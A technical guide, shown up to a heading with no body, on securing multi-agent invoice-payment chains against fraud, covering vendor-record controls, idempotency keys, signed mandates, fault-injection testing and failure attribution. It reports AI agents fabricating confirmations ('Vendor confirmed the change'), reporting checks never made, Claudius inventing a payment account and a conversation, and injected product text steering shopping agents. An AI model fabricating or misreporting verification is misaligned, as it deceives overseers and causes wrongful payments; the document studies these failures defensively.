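| Person | Unusual cases, and errors that evidence from outside the chain reveals | Errors that a summary hides, and small errors in a long queue | Minutes of work and a longer wait |

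Giving a model the source changes what it can check more than replacing it with another model does. A reviewer that can open the supplier's letter doesn't have to guess what it says. It can notice that the letter is about a new postal address and never mentions a bank account, although it may still misread the letter.

Matching against a record is the strongest check for exact values, as Singh and Pawar's results suggest, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing a message sounds. But a match only shows that two entries agree. If a fraudster has already changed the supplier's record, a forged invoice will match it.

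People are expensive, but their errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli estimates that a human panel provides 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate is approximate because it uses labels drawn at random from a pool of annotators and doesn't track individual people. A clerk who sees only "vendor check passed" has no more information than the reviewer agent, so the request should include the invoice, the supplier's record and the exact claim in doubt.

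For the payables chain, the cheapest reliable combination starts with a program that compares every amount and account number with the records. A reviewer agent on a different model then checks claims that need interpretation, such as what a letter confirms, with the letter in front of it. If the reviewer objects or can't find the evidence, the invoice goes to a clerk. At three minutes per invoice, clerks would need 50 hours a day to check 1,000 invoices, but only one hour to check the 20 that the program and the reviewer could not settle.

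A vote among copies of the intake agent could help with poor scans, where each copy may misread a different digit. Even then, the program should compare the number that wins the vote with the supplier's record. If the account is new and nothing on file confirms it, more agents can't confirm it either, so the invoice has to wait until someone calls the supplier.

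## Stopping an unverified vendor claim from becoming a payment

The chain will hold an invoice until someone calls the supplier only if it cannot pay without that call. In many designs, a few words from one agent are enough to make the next agent release the money without it.

### Four messages and a payment

In this constructed example, the payables chain has none of the checks from the earlier sections. Supplier 114 has delivered 40 pumps at $1,205 each, and its invoice for $48,200 arrives by email. A fraudster with access to the supplier's mailbox has replaced the bank details on the invoice and added a line: "Our bank details have changed. Please use the new account." The company allows the chain to pay a verified vendor without asking anyone if the amount is under $50,000.

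| Sender | Receiver | Message | Basis for the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Vendor agent | "Invoice 2291, supplier 114, $48,200, new account ending 7730. Vendor confirmed the change." | The line on the invoice |
| Vendor agent | Approval agent | `account: 7730, bank_status: verified` | The intake agent's sentence |
| Approval agent | Payment agent | "Verified vendor, under the $50,000 limit. Approved." | The status field and the amount |
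| Payment agent | Bank | Pay $48,200 to the account ending 7730 | The word "approved" |

The intake agent received a request for a change and reported that the change had been confirmed, when it had not. The vendor agent then recorded that report as a one-word status, "verified". Someone reading the intake agent's sentence could still have asked who confirmed the change and how, but the status doesn't prompt those questions. The approval agent treated the status as permission to pay, because the company's rule allows payment when the status is "verified".

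The approval agent and the payment agent both followed their instructions correctly. Replacing the approval agent with ordinary code would not have helped either:

```
if bank_status == "verified" and amount < 50000:
    approve(invoice)
```

This code always gives the same answer for the same input, but a model wrote one of the inputs, so anyone who can get the vendor agent to write "verified" can trigger a payment of almost $50,000.

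### Truth and authority

The chain treated the word "verified" as settling two separate questions, whether the account ending 7730 belonged to supplier 114 and who was allowed to release $48,200 of the company's money.

A chain can identify the right account without having authority to pay, or have that authority and pay the wrong account. If the supplier really had changed banks, the money would have reached the right company, but nobody entitled to spend it would have agreed to the payment. Evidence about the account, however good, doesn't give an agent permission to pay. Conversely, a finance manager may be entitled to approve $48,200 and still approve it for a fraudster's account, since her approval doesn't change who owns the account.

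Text written by another agent can't authorize a payment, because the receiving agent can't tell a real approval from a sentence that looks like one. "Approved by finance" reads the same whether a manager approved the payment, a model made the sentence up, or a fraudster hid it in white text on the invoice. If the chain acts on those words, anyone who can get text into it can trigger a payment.

It has to come from a person who holds it or from a *system of record*, the database that the company treats as the official version of a fact. The program that sends the money should look there itself. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set the same requirement for Google's agent-payment protocol, where each party must check signatures and limits for itself and not rely on what another party asserts. In the payables chain, the payment agent could have a single tool for paying:

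```
def pay(invoice_id):
    invoice  = ledger.get(invoice_id)
    account  = vendor_file.account_of(invoice.supplier)
    approval = approvals.get(invoice_id)
    if approval is None or not approval.covers(invoice.amount, account):
        return hold(invoice_id)
    return bank.send(account, invoice.amount, key=approval.payment_id)
```

The agent supplies only an invoice number. It can't choose the account, the amount or the approval, so a false sentence in its history can't redirect the money. In the example, the program would find the supplier's old account, ending 3316, but no approval, so it would hold the invoice.

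The company can still automate most payments. The finance director could sign a standing rule that lets the program pay matched invoices under $50,000 to accounts that have not changed. She is then the one authorizing these payments, and the program checks the records to confirm that each payment meets her conditions. This works only if agents can't write to those records.

### Payment errors in Project Vend

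In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius took payments through Venmo, but for a time told customers to send their money to an account it had hallucinated. It also invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, where no such person worked. An agent could invent a conversation with a supplier in the same way.

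Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company added an agent as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius from giving away discounts and goods. The new agent announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved almost 90% of them overall. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

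Something similar to the invoice case happened in the same phase. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, which had authority over the shop, an employee claimed that a whole part of the organisation had voted for one option. Claudius accepted this as the result without evidence. Someone then suggested naming the agent after an employee called Mihir, and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had become the chief executive. The people running the project had to restore the agent to its post.

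Claudius's mistakes did less damage because it had no payment interface in either phase, so it had to ask a person before it bought anything. Anthropic also counts required procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before quoting them, among its most effective changes. The project used Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4.0 and 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, and employees often tried to trick the agent. Its errors therefore don't show how often a current payables agent would fail, but no agent can send money without a payment interface, whichever model it runs on.

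### Controls from supplier-payment guidance

Fraudsters were changing suppliers' bank details long before agents processed invoices. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses for 2025 from business email compromise, in which fraudsters use hacked or imitated business mailboxes to redirect payments. Most of the controls that finance offices have developed against this fraud also work for agents with small changes.

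Control starts with the *vendor master file*, the record of each supplier's name, contacts and bank account. In *Protect your vendor master file from fraudsters* (2023), the Washington State Auditor's Office advises that clerks who process payables should not be able to add suppliers or change their details. Under the same rule, the vendor agent may read the file and request a change, but only a person outside the payables team can apply it. A program should also report every change to the file, since the office's *Are your ACH internal controls strong enough to protect you from fraudsters?* includes monitoring for unauthorised changes. Control of this file alone would have kept the false "verified" from affecting the account that the payment program uses.

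Before changing a supplier's account details, an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file, never one from the invoice or the e-mail. FBI IC3 (2024) also recommends verifying account changes through a secondary channel. Incoming calls don't count because fraudsters can fake them, as the Massachusetts Comptroller's *Personally VERIFY vendor invoices and change requests before processing* warns. The employee should ask the supplier to state the new account number instead of reading it out for confirmation. MOREnet's *Verify Before Trust*, a set of tips for finance staff, recommends documenting every verification. In an agent chain, the caller must enter that record under their own login, because otherwise an agent could report a call that nobody made.

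The phone number on file can be false. In *How to prevent ACH and bank fraud* (2020), on electronic bank transfers, the Washington State Auditor's Office describes a case in which hackers got into a supplier's mailbox and asked a government agency to update only the supplier's contact details. The agency e-mailed the known address to check, and the hackers confirmed the change. They then asked the agency to change the supplier's bank account. The agency followed its procedure by phoning the number in its system, which now belonged to the hackers. The office recommends requiring a second form of approval for contact changes and keeping a log of them for staff to consult whenever they receive a request to change bank details. A program can check the log automatically. For example, if a supplier's phone number has changed in the past 90 days, the program can show the employee making the call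 the previous number and require another way of reaching the supplier.

Calling the supplier on the correct phone number doesn't rule out fraud. Richardson (2026), in *AP Fraud Bootcamp*, a training course for payables staff, warns that the confirmation call is "not a Silver Bullet". Fraudsters may contact the supplier under a pretext beforehand to learn the answers the caller will ask for. Checks of who owns a bank account can also fail, because a fraudster can open an account with the supplier's name, address and tax number.

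Matching the purchase order, delivery receipt and invoice catches a different kind of fraud. The program pays only what all three support. If the company ordered 40 pumps and only 32 arrived, it would owe 32 × $1,205 = $38,560, and the program would hold the other $9,640. An invoice for goods that nobody ordered would fail. But the invoice in the example passes, because the order and the delivery are real and only the bank account is false, so the system must never treat a "match passed" message as evidence about the account.

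*Separation of duties* means that no single person can carry a payment through from start to finish. *Bank Account Fraud Prevention*, guidance from the Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA), calls for two parties on every wire and electronic transfer, one to initiate it and one to release it. Splitting the work among four agents doesn't guarantee this separation. If they share a login, any of them can perform every step, and if they share a model, one misleading document may cause the same error in all of them. Each agent needs its own credentials, with only the permissions its job requires. If the vendor's bank account has changed, a person should release the payment.

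Amount limits cap the loss from a mistake but don't show whether the claim is true. GFOA recommends an additional review of checks above a set amount. The $50,000 limit had no effect in the example because the invoice was $1,800 below it, and a fraudster who knows the limit can stay under it or split a large sum into several invoices. The program should also limit the monthly total paid to each supplier and account. Every payment to a changed account should require human approval until verification is complete.

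A delay gives the real supplier time to object. Banner Bank's *You Have the Power to Protect your Business from Email Scammers* advises customers to "Act slow" and verify any change before acting on it. Code can enforce a fixed hold, for example five working days from the change, and notify every contact who was on file before it. The length of the hold should balance the risk of fraud against the harm of paying an honest supplier late. No agent should be able to shorten it, however urgent the invoice sounds. The delay is more useful before payment than after, because once the money has left, the company depends on banks and police to freeze it. FBI IC3 asks victims to report a loss as soon as possible and says only that it may be able to help.

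The last control is the screen on which a person approves the payment. It should show the evidence and not an agent's verdict:

```
Invoice 2291                  $48,200, supplier 114
Account on file               3316, since June 2021
Account on this invoice       7730, never used before
Wording on the invoice        "Our bank details have changed."
Call to supplier              NONE RECORDED
Supplier's phone number       unchanged since June 2021
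Order and receipt             40 pumps ordered, 40 received
```

Ordinary code should fill in this screen directly from the records. An agent may add a comment below, marked as unverified, but it should not be able to hide or reword a line. "None recorded" is the most important entry on the screen, and a summary could easily leave it out.

### What another check is worth

Suppose the company receives 20 requests a month to change a supplier's account. For a worst case, assume that all 20 are fraudulent, that each would lead to one payment of $48,200, and that a check misses 25% of them. The 25% is illustrative, not measured. The last column gives the average monthly loss if one request in 100 is fraudulent.

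| Checks | Bad payments if all 20 are fraudulent | Monthly loss | Average monthly loss if 1 in 100 is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 20 × 0.25 = 5 | $241,000 | $2,410 |
| Two independent checks | 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 | $60,250 | $603 |
| Two checks with the same blind spots | 5 | $241,000 | $2,410 |

The government agency in Washington checked by e-mail and by phone, but both checks reached the hackers because both relied on contact details that the hackers controlled. If two checks' errors overlapped as much as the average Kohli measured among models, the checks would leave a worst-case loss of about $131,000.

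Twenty 15-minute calls a month take five staff hours, which cost $200 at an assumed $40 an hour. If the calls are independent of the existing check and also miss 25% of fraudulent requests, they prevent $180,750 of losses in the worst case. They would pay for themselves if about one request in 900 were fraudulent, which at this volume means one attempt in nearly four years. This comparison leaves out the cost of late payments and unanswered calls, but those costs would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

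### Paying twice and paying without approval

These controls depend on each approval leading to only one payment, but a retry loop can cause several. Suppose the bank makes a payment but its reply gets lost. The request times out, the program sends it again, and the bank treats it as a new payment. Three such payments would total $144,600 for one invoice of $48,200.

An *idempotency key* is a unique label on a request that makes the request take effect only once, even if it is sent again. The bank stores the key with the result of the first request. If the same request arrives again with that key, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. If the key arrives with a different amount or account, the bank should refuse the request. If the bank doesn't support these keys, the program has to look up the payment before retrying, and give the case to a clerk if the outcome is still unclear.

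Every attempt at an approved payment has to use the same key, because a new key for each attempt offers no protection. The program should create the key before the first attempt and store it outside the agent's history. A model that writes the request again may change its details, as the restored agents did in Zheng, Yang and colleagues' test. In the `pay` function above, the key comes from the approval record, so the agent never handles it.

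An idempotency key doesn't catch an invoice that enters the system twice, since each copy could get its own approval and key. The Washington State Auditor's Office warns that duplicate supplier records raise this risk, and cites industry estimates that 0.8% to 2% of an organisation's payments are duplicates. The program should also compare each new invoice's supplier, number and amount with those already paid, and merge duplicate supplier records so that the comparison works.

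A loop, a deadlock and a false claim can also cause a larger loss together than any of them would alone. Suppose the company now requires the manager's approval for invoice 2291, but its program treats four hours of silence as consent.

| Time | Event | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 16:00 | The approval agent asks the manager to approve a "verified" account. She is waiting for a confirmation letter that the blocked vendor agent must send | Fabricated claim, then deadlock |
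| Friday, 20:00 | The request times out, and the program records "approved" | Silence becomes authority |
| Friday, 20:01 | The bank pays $48,200, but its reply gets lost | None yet |
| Friday, 20:02 | The program retries without a key, and the bank pays again | Repeated payment |
| Monday, 09:00 | The vendor agent finds two successful payments to the account and accepts the next invoice on that basis | Cascade |

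The company has lost $96,400, and the fraudster's account now looks better established. A cap of one retry would have allowed both payments. An idempotency key would have stopped the second payment but not the first. Keeping the invoice on hold would have stopped both that evening, but the manager could still have approved the payment on Monday if her screen had said only "verified". To prevent the last step, the program must not treat an earlier payment as proof of who owns the account.

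### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses a similar problem in online shopping, where an agent buys something for a user and the seller needs proof that the user agreed. The proof is a *mandate*, a cryptographically signed digital document that states what the agent may buy or pay. A program computes the signature from the document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed.

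AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses one mandate for the goods and another for the payment. Both contain a hash of the seller's signed offer, so nobody can apply the payment to a different purchase. If the user is present, she sees and approves the finished purchase. If she will be away, she first signs an *open* mandate with limits such as a budget, and the agent later signs a *closed* mandate for one specific purchase. The seller and the payment companies check the closed mandate against her limits.

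Those checks must run in deterministic code, and the screen where the user gives consent must not rely on a language model. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* explains that "all LLMs and Agents MUST be considered potential attackers".

The same idea would fit the payables chain. The finance manager could sign a mandate to pay supplier 114 up to $50,000 at the account ending 3316 before the end of the month. A request to pay the account ending 7730 would then fail the comparison with the mandate, whatever the agents had written about it. AP2 is not yet a ready-made solution, because its first version supports cards and similar methods, and real-time bank transfers are still only planned. The standards are also unfinished. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for passkeys, announced that it would develop agent-payment specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable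 Intent. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines three other protocols, x402, MPP and ACP, alongside AP2.

A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this content and that nobody has altered it since. It can settle a dispute over which account the manager approved. It doesn't prove that the account belongs to the supplier, that the manager saw the evidence, or that she used the key herself. If she signs a mandate for the account ending 7730 because her screen shows "vendor verified", every later check of the signature will succeed, even if the account isn't the supplier's.

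Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested this weakness by placing misleading text in product descriptions. In one attack, a single factual claim, such as one about stock, led the agent to choose a more expensive product than it otherwise would have. The attack succeeded in 73.3% of trials with a Gemini Flash-Lite model, from the family that AP2's sample agents use by default. The basket was consistent with the seller's listing, so signature checks could not catch the attack. Success depended heavily on the model, and the rate was 1.2% with one model from another company.

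The researchers also built a defence that ties each basket to the listing and each request for payment details to the user's session. It blocked their other two attacks, which put instructions in the text, with no false alarms. A false factual claim creates no mismatch with the listing or the session, so the defence can only show the user spending that she did not authorise and ask her to confirm it. The intake agent's "vendor confirmed the change" is a claim of this kind.

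Limits help only if the mandate contains them. Louck and colleagues found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents, the one for purchases with the user present, creates mandates with no limits, and that the accompanying software treats an empty list of limits as having no violations. In the payables chain, a mandate that didn't name an account would let the fraudster's invoice through with a valid signature. The program should reject any mandate that leaves out the account, the maximum amount or the expiry date.

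Aviv and colleagues reach the same conclusion about signatures from a broader search. They catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one way of deploying it. They demonstrated all eight on a system they built, because no complete public deployment was available. Their results therefore show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they are.

To prevent double payments, AP2 also forbids an agent from signing a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. If the receipt gets lost, the agent has to wait, which can leave the purchase stuck. Payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates, but the rule doesn't require them to. A company that adopts signed mandates therefore still needs its own idempotency keys and a way to ask the bank what happened to the first request.

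## Testing the chain and tracing a failure to its source

A company can test its limits, locks and payment checks by deliberately causing each failure in a copy of the chain connected to a simulated bank. Engineers call this *fault injection*. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults in the messages between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by waiting for them in a live system.

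*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes llmmas-otel, a program that can insert a fault into a message between agents, a model call or a tool call. The program also stores matching *traces* (logs of every model call, tool call and message in a run) from runs with and without the fault, but people still have to compare them by hand.

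### A tool that always answers "try again"

To test for endless loops, the tester replaces the company register with a stand-in that answers every query with "Temporarily unavailable, try again". The vendor agent receives an invoice with a new bank account, which gives it good reason to keep querying the register. The tester records whether the run stops, how much it costs and how long the chain takes to report the problem. A run also fails the test if it stops on time but marks the account as verified.

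The stand-in needs several versions. One adds the current time to each reply, to test the repetition detector, and another never replies, to test the wall-clock limit. The tester also has to test the feedback paths between agents, for example with a scripted approval agent that rejects every report.

In another version, the register fails twice and then works. The chain should finish this invoice normally. If it doesn't, its limits are too tight.

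*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) shows why testers should check more than whether a run finishes. The researchers injected permanent, temporary and intermittent faults between agents and their tools, using two model sizes and three agent programs. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet the larger model's completion rate under faults was still 91.1%, so counting completed runs would have hidden much of the damage. The larger model also kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. This may not hold for other models, since both came from the gpt-oss family. Even so, a company should repeat its tests after an upgrade instead of assuming that the new model handles faults better.

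The number of repeated steps is a poor measure too. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) examined agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Over 90% of the successful runs with the model Kimi-K2 contained repeated steps, partly because an agent may need to check the same reading several times to see whether a repair has worked.

### Two agents that each hold what the other needs

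For the deadlock test, two copies of the vendor agent process invoices from suppliers 114 and 203, which share a bank account. The copies might rarely deadlock on their own, because one often finishes before the other needs the same record. The test program therefore pauses each copy when it gets its first lock and resumes both once each holds one.

If the code enforces a fixed locking order, the two copies never reach that point, so the pause needs a time limit. Both jobs should finish normally after the limit expires.

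That run tests prevention. To test detection, the tester switches off the locking order in the test copy so that the agents block each other, and measures the time from the request that completes the deadlock to the alarm. An orchestrator with a wait-for graph should raise the alarm within seconds. It should then cancel one job, release that job's locks and let the other finish.

Deadlocks over questions need their own test, in which a script plays the manager who won't approve a bank account until she gets the confirmation letter. The tester should also leave one wait out of the graph to see whether the timeout catches it. In a final version, one agent takes eight minutes to reply, and the chain, with a ten-minute timeout, should keep waiting for it.

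### A false vendor statement at the first step

After the intake agent reads an invoice, the test program replaces the agent's message with one that gives the account ending in 7730 and adds "Vendor confirmed the change". Singh and Pawar planted their false figures in the same way. The supplier's record still contains the old account, and the simulated bank logs every payment request.

The tester separately counts how many false claims reach the payment agent and how many wrong payments the chain blocks. If the payment program takes the account from the supplier's record, every false claim could reach the payment agent without causing a wrong payment. The chain would pass the test for wrong payments but depend entirely on one control. Switching off one control at a time shows whether the others would catch the claim.

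Searching the last message for "7730" would undercount the claims that get through, because the claim may have become "vendor check passed" by then. The tester should follow the provenance record instead and have a person read a sample of the final messages.

The wording of the planted claims should vary, since Xie and colleagues found that agents accept an official-looking notice far more often than a plain statement. Some should enter at the vendor agent, after the first check. Some test invoices should contain genuine account changes, with a recorded call to the supplier, because a chain that blocks every change would otherwise get a perfect score.

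### Measures and pass marks

The pass marks below are starting points for the payables chain, not published standards. A company that could lose more from one wrong payment should set stricter ones.

| Test | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Tool answers "try again" | Share of runs that stop | All |
| | Cost at stopping | At most 150 model calls |
| | Time until a clerk receives the invoice | At most 10 minutes |
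| Agents block each other | Time to detection | 10 seconds if the graph shows the waits, otherwise 10 minutes |
| | Share of runs in which each invoice is finished or with a clerk | All |
| False vendor statement | Share of false claims that reach the last agent without a warning | Under 5% |
| | Share of wrong payments blocked | All |
| Good invoices, slow agents and brief faults | Share that the chain handles without a false alarm | At least 95% |

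Where the pass mark is "all", ordinary code should guarantee the result, so a single failure means the code has a bug or agents have bypassed it. The pass mark for false claims is lower because recognising them depends partly on a model.

### How many runs are enough

No number of tests can prove that a chain never fails, but clean runs do put an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail. If the chain fails in a share *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

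(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | 3/*n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

A chain that completes 20 test runs without failing could still fail about one time in seven, so the 20 runs without a deadlock in DPBench were weak evidence. Claiming a failure rate below 1% requires about 300 clean runs.

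One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. To allow one failure and still claim less than 1%, a tester needs about 475 runs. The 5% mark on false claims allows up to eight failures in 300 runs. The tester has to choose these numbers before starting, because anyone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will overstate the chain's reliability. If the team changes the chain after a failure, the count starts again at zero.

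Even a good chain can fail during testing. If its true failure rate is 0.1%, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs.

Repeating the same invoice 300 times is much less informative than testing 300 different ones. Suppose the tester runs 30 invoices ten times each, and the correlation between results for the same invoice is 0.5. Kohli's formula for effective votes, applied to runs, gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent runs per invoice, or about 55 in total. This raises the bound to about 5.5%, from the 1% that 300 independent runs would give.

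The 300 runs are for results that depend on what a model writes, and some controls need far fewer. A turn cap, for example, is a counter in ordinary code, so the tester can replace the model with a script that always requests another tool call. One run for each feedback path then tests the cap under the worst behaviour a model could produce, and it costs almost no money.

These tests measure how often the chain fails when a fault is present. If the register breaks down for 2% of invoices and the chain fails to stop in less than 1% of those cases, it fails to stop for less than 0.02% of all live invoices. At 1,000 invoices a day, that is at most about one failure every five days.

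### What a trace must contain

After a failure, the team first saves the trace, before a restart or clean-up job deletes any of it. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), failed runs of agent systems often finish without a hard error signal, so the program has to record everything from the start instead of logging only after an error.

| Entry in the trace | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Run, job and step numbers, times, and the step that triggered this one | Putting the events in order when agents work in parallel |
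| The exact text sent to the model, after any trimming, and its reply | Seeing what information the agent had |
| Model version, settings, prompts and code version | Running the same step again |
| Every tool call with its arguments and result | Telling a real check from an invented one |
| Every message as sent and as delivered, with its provenance record | Finding claims that changed at a hand-off |
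| Requests for locks and answers, and when each wait began and ended | Reconstructing a deadlock |
| Turn counts, budgets and limits after each step | Finding a limit that did not apply or that the program reset |
| Version numbers of supplier records and approvals | Replaying the run with the same facts |

An operator of a chain with many jobs also needs to find the step that caused an alarm quickly. The observability software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, organizes its logs into sessions, which contain traces, which in turn contain *spans*, or single operations. Traces of a payables chain contain bank details, so they need the same access restrictions as the supplier records.

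### Finding the first wrong step

The last visible error is usually a poor guide to the cause. For invoice 2291, that error was a payment to the account ending 7730, but the payment agent had followed its instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises attributing a failure to the first upstream fault that the trace can support, because blaming the last error confuses where someone noticed the problem with what caused it.

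In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error *decisive* if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If several errors meet that test, they choose the earliest.

The first unsupported statement in the trace of invoice 2291 is the intake agent's "Vendor confirmed the change". The team restores the run to that point, replaces the sentence with "The invoice includes an unconfirmed request to change the account", and lets the later agents continue. If the chain now holds the invoice instead of paying it, the intake agent's sentence was the decisive error. Correcting the vendor agent's "verified" might also have prevented the payment, but that error came later.

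One replay isn't enough, because the model may write something different each time. The team can run the rest of the chain 20 times with the correction and 20 times without it. If the invoice ends up on hold in 18 of the runs with the correction and only two of those without it, the difference is too large to be chance. If the results are similar, the team has probably corrected the wrong step, or an error further along leads to the same payment. All the replays need the simulated bank, since a restored agent may repeat an action it has already completed.

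Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that every agent acts correctly after the corrected step, but in such a replay, real agents may make a new mistake.

The decisive step is also not always the best place for a repair. A new prompt might make the intake agent more careful, but a payment program that reads the account from the supplier's record would stop the same error wherever it arose. When the team replays an endless loop with a working register, the run ends normally and shows only what set off the loop. The team has to fix the missing limit, which doesn't appear as a wrong step. For every failure, the team should therefore ask which control should have stopped it. After the repair, it adds the case to the tests and reruns them all, because fixing one failure can cause another.

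### How well models assign blame

Reading traces takes a long time. Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. For its 184 cases, three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step. The labelling took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per case, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to do the same job in three ways: read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stop at the first error, or repeatedly decide which half contained the error. The table gives plain averages over the two kinds of system in the dataset, both when GPT-4o had the correct answer to the original task and when it didn't.

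| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two figures that other works usually quote, 53.5% and 14.2%, therefore belong to different methods. The best result for steps was also only slightly better than guessing. Giving the step-by-step method the correct answer raised the share of decisive steps it found in the automatically generated systems from 15.3% to 25.5%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

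Combining two of the methods raised step accuracy in the hand-built system from 7.9% to 12.3% but used about 149,000 tokens instead of 88,000. The results were more useful when combined across many failures, because all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often in the hand-built system. A team with many failures could use them to decide which agent to examine first.

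In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer models find the step responsible for a fabricated claim or similar error. Their dataset contains 693 runs averaging 7.6 steps, and 443 of the runs have such an error. The best of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% in runs of up to five steps to 23.9% in runs of eleven or more.

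Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four models agreed completely, so the remaining cases are harder than a normal sample. People also found them hard, initially agreeing on the step in only 77.9% of cases.

The models did worst on tool-use errors. The paper's detailed results show that five commercial models averaged 11.6% accuracy on these errors, although its summary gives that figure as the best model's accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 14.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five with 19.4%. These errors matter for the payables chain because they include missing calls, as when the vendor agent reports a check it never made. An ordinary program can find that error more reliably by checking whether the trace contains a query to the register before the word "verified".

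Later methods have improved on the first Who&When results. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to encode the text of each step, then looks for abrupt changes between steps. It reports significantly better results than earlier methods based on language models, with much less computation. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a method called AgentLocate was tested on the logs of the hand-built system using a small Qwen model. It placed the error less than five steps from its true position more often than competing methods did, but many predictions were still more than 30 steps off.

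Two papers from October 2026 suggest that the problem remains open. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy of the methods it compares on both parts of Who&When, but every method was still much better at identifying the responsible agent than the step. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal states instead of prompting it for an answer. They found that these states hardly distinguished the steps that caused a failure from the others, and trained a separate program to bring out the difference.

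Of the three failures, this research covers only fabricated facts well. Who&When describes systems in which exactly one agent acts at a time, so its logs can't contain two agents blocking each other. AgentHallu leaves out runs that ended at a turn limit, which excludes most loops. For deadlocks and loops, a record of waits and counters is probably more useful than a model's analysis of the log.

A team that plants test faults in its chain knows where each one is, so it can measure how well a model identifies the faulty step. If the model names the right step in only 30 of 100 runs, its answer about a real failure is a suggestion about where to look, and the team has to confirm it with a replay. Runs with planted faults can also serve as training data. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), the developers of AgenTracer trained an 8-billion-parameter model on runs that they had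 labelled through fault injection and replay.

### Counting the kinds of failure

Once a team has explained several failures, it can count how often each kind occurs. The best-known scheme for this is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by reading traces that averaged more than 15,000 lines. MAST sorts failures into 14 modes, grouped into faults in the system's design, in how agents work together, and in checking the result. The latest version draws on 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks.

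Step repetition accounts for 15.7% of the failures in that version, and agents not recognizing when to stop accounts for 12.4%. These are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several, so 15.7% is not the share of runs stuck in a loop. The shares also depend on the sample, and an earlier version with about 200 traces gave 17.1% and 9.8%, respectively.

Experts applied the scheme inconsistently at first. Cemri and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.24 in the first round and reached 0.88 after the definitions were revised. The model judge that labelled the full dataset agreed with the experts with a kappa of 0.77.

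MAST covers the three failures unevenly. Repetition and unawareness of stopping conditions correspond to loops, and missing or incorrect verification lets false claims through. None of the 14 modes is a deadlock, so a team using MAST has to add a mode for it. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 39 of the 50 failures it sampled from reports on GitHub didn't fit any MAST mode. According to the same paper, MAST does make finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

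A frequent failure mode isn't necessarily harmful. Sebin and colleagues found harmless repetition in successful runs, while incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure across the three models they tested. Yet their closing list puts incorrect verification among the faults a system can recover from, so a team should compare successful and failed runs of its own chain before deciding what to fix.

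A small sample of failed traces is enough to start diagnosing failures and set priorities, but a type of failure that doesn't appear in it may still exist. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, random samples of 50 failed traces contained every main category of failure and 80.8% of the 26 detailed types. Finding 99.2% of the types took 2,000 traces.

### What published guidance asks for

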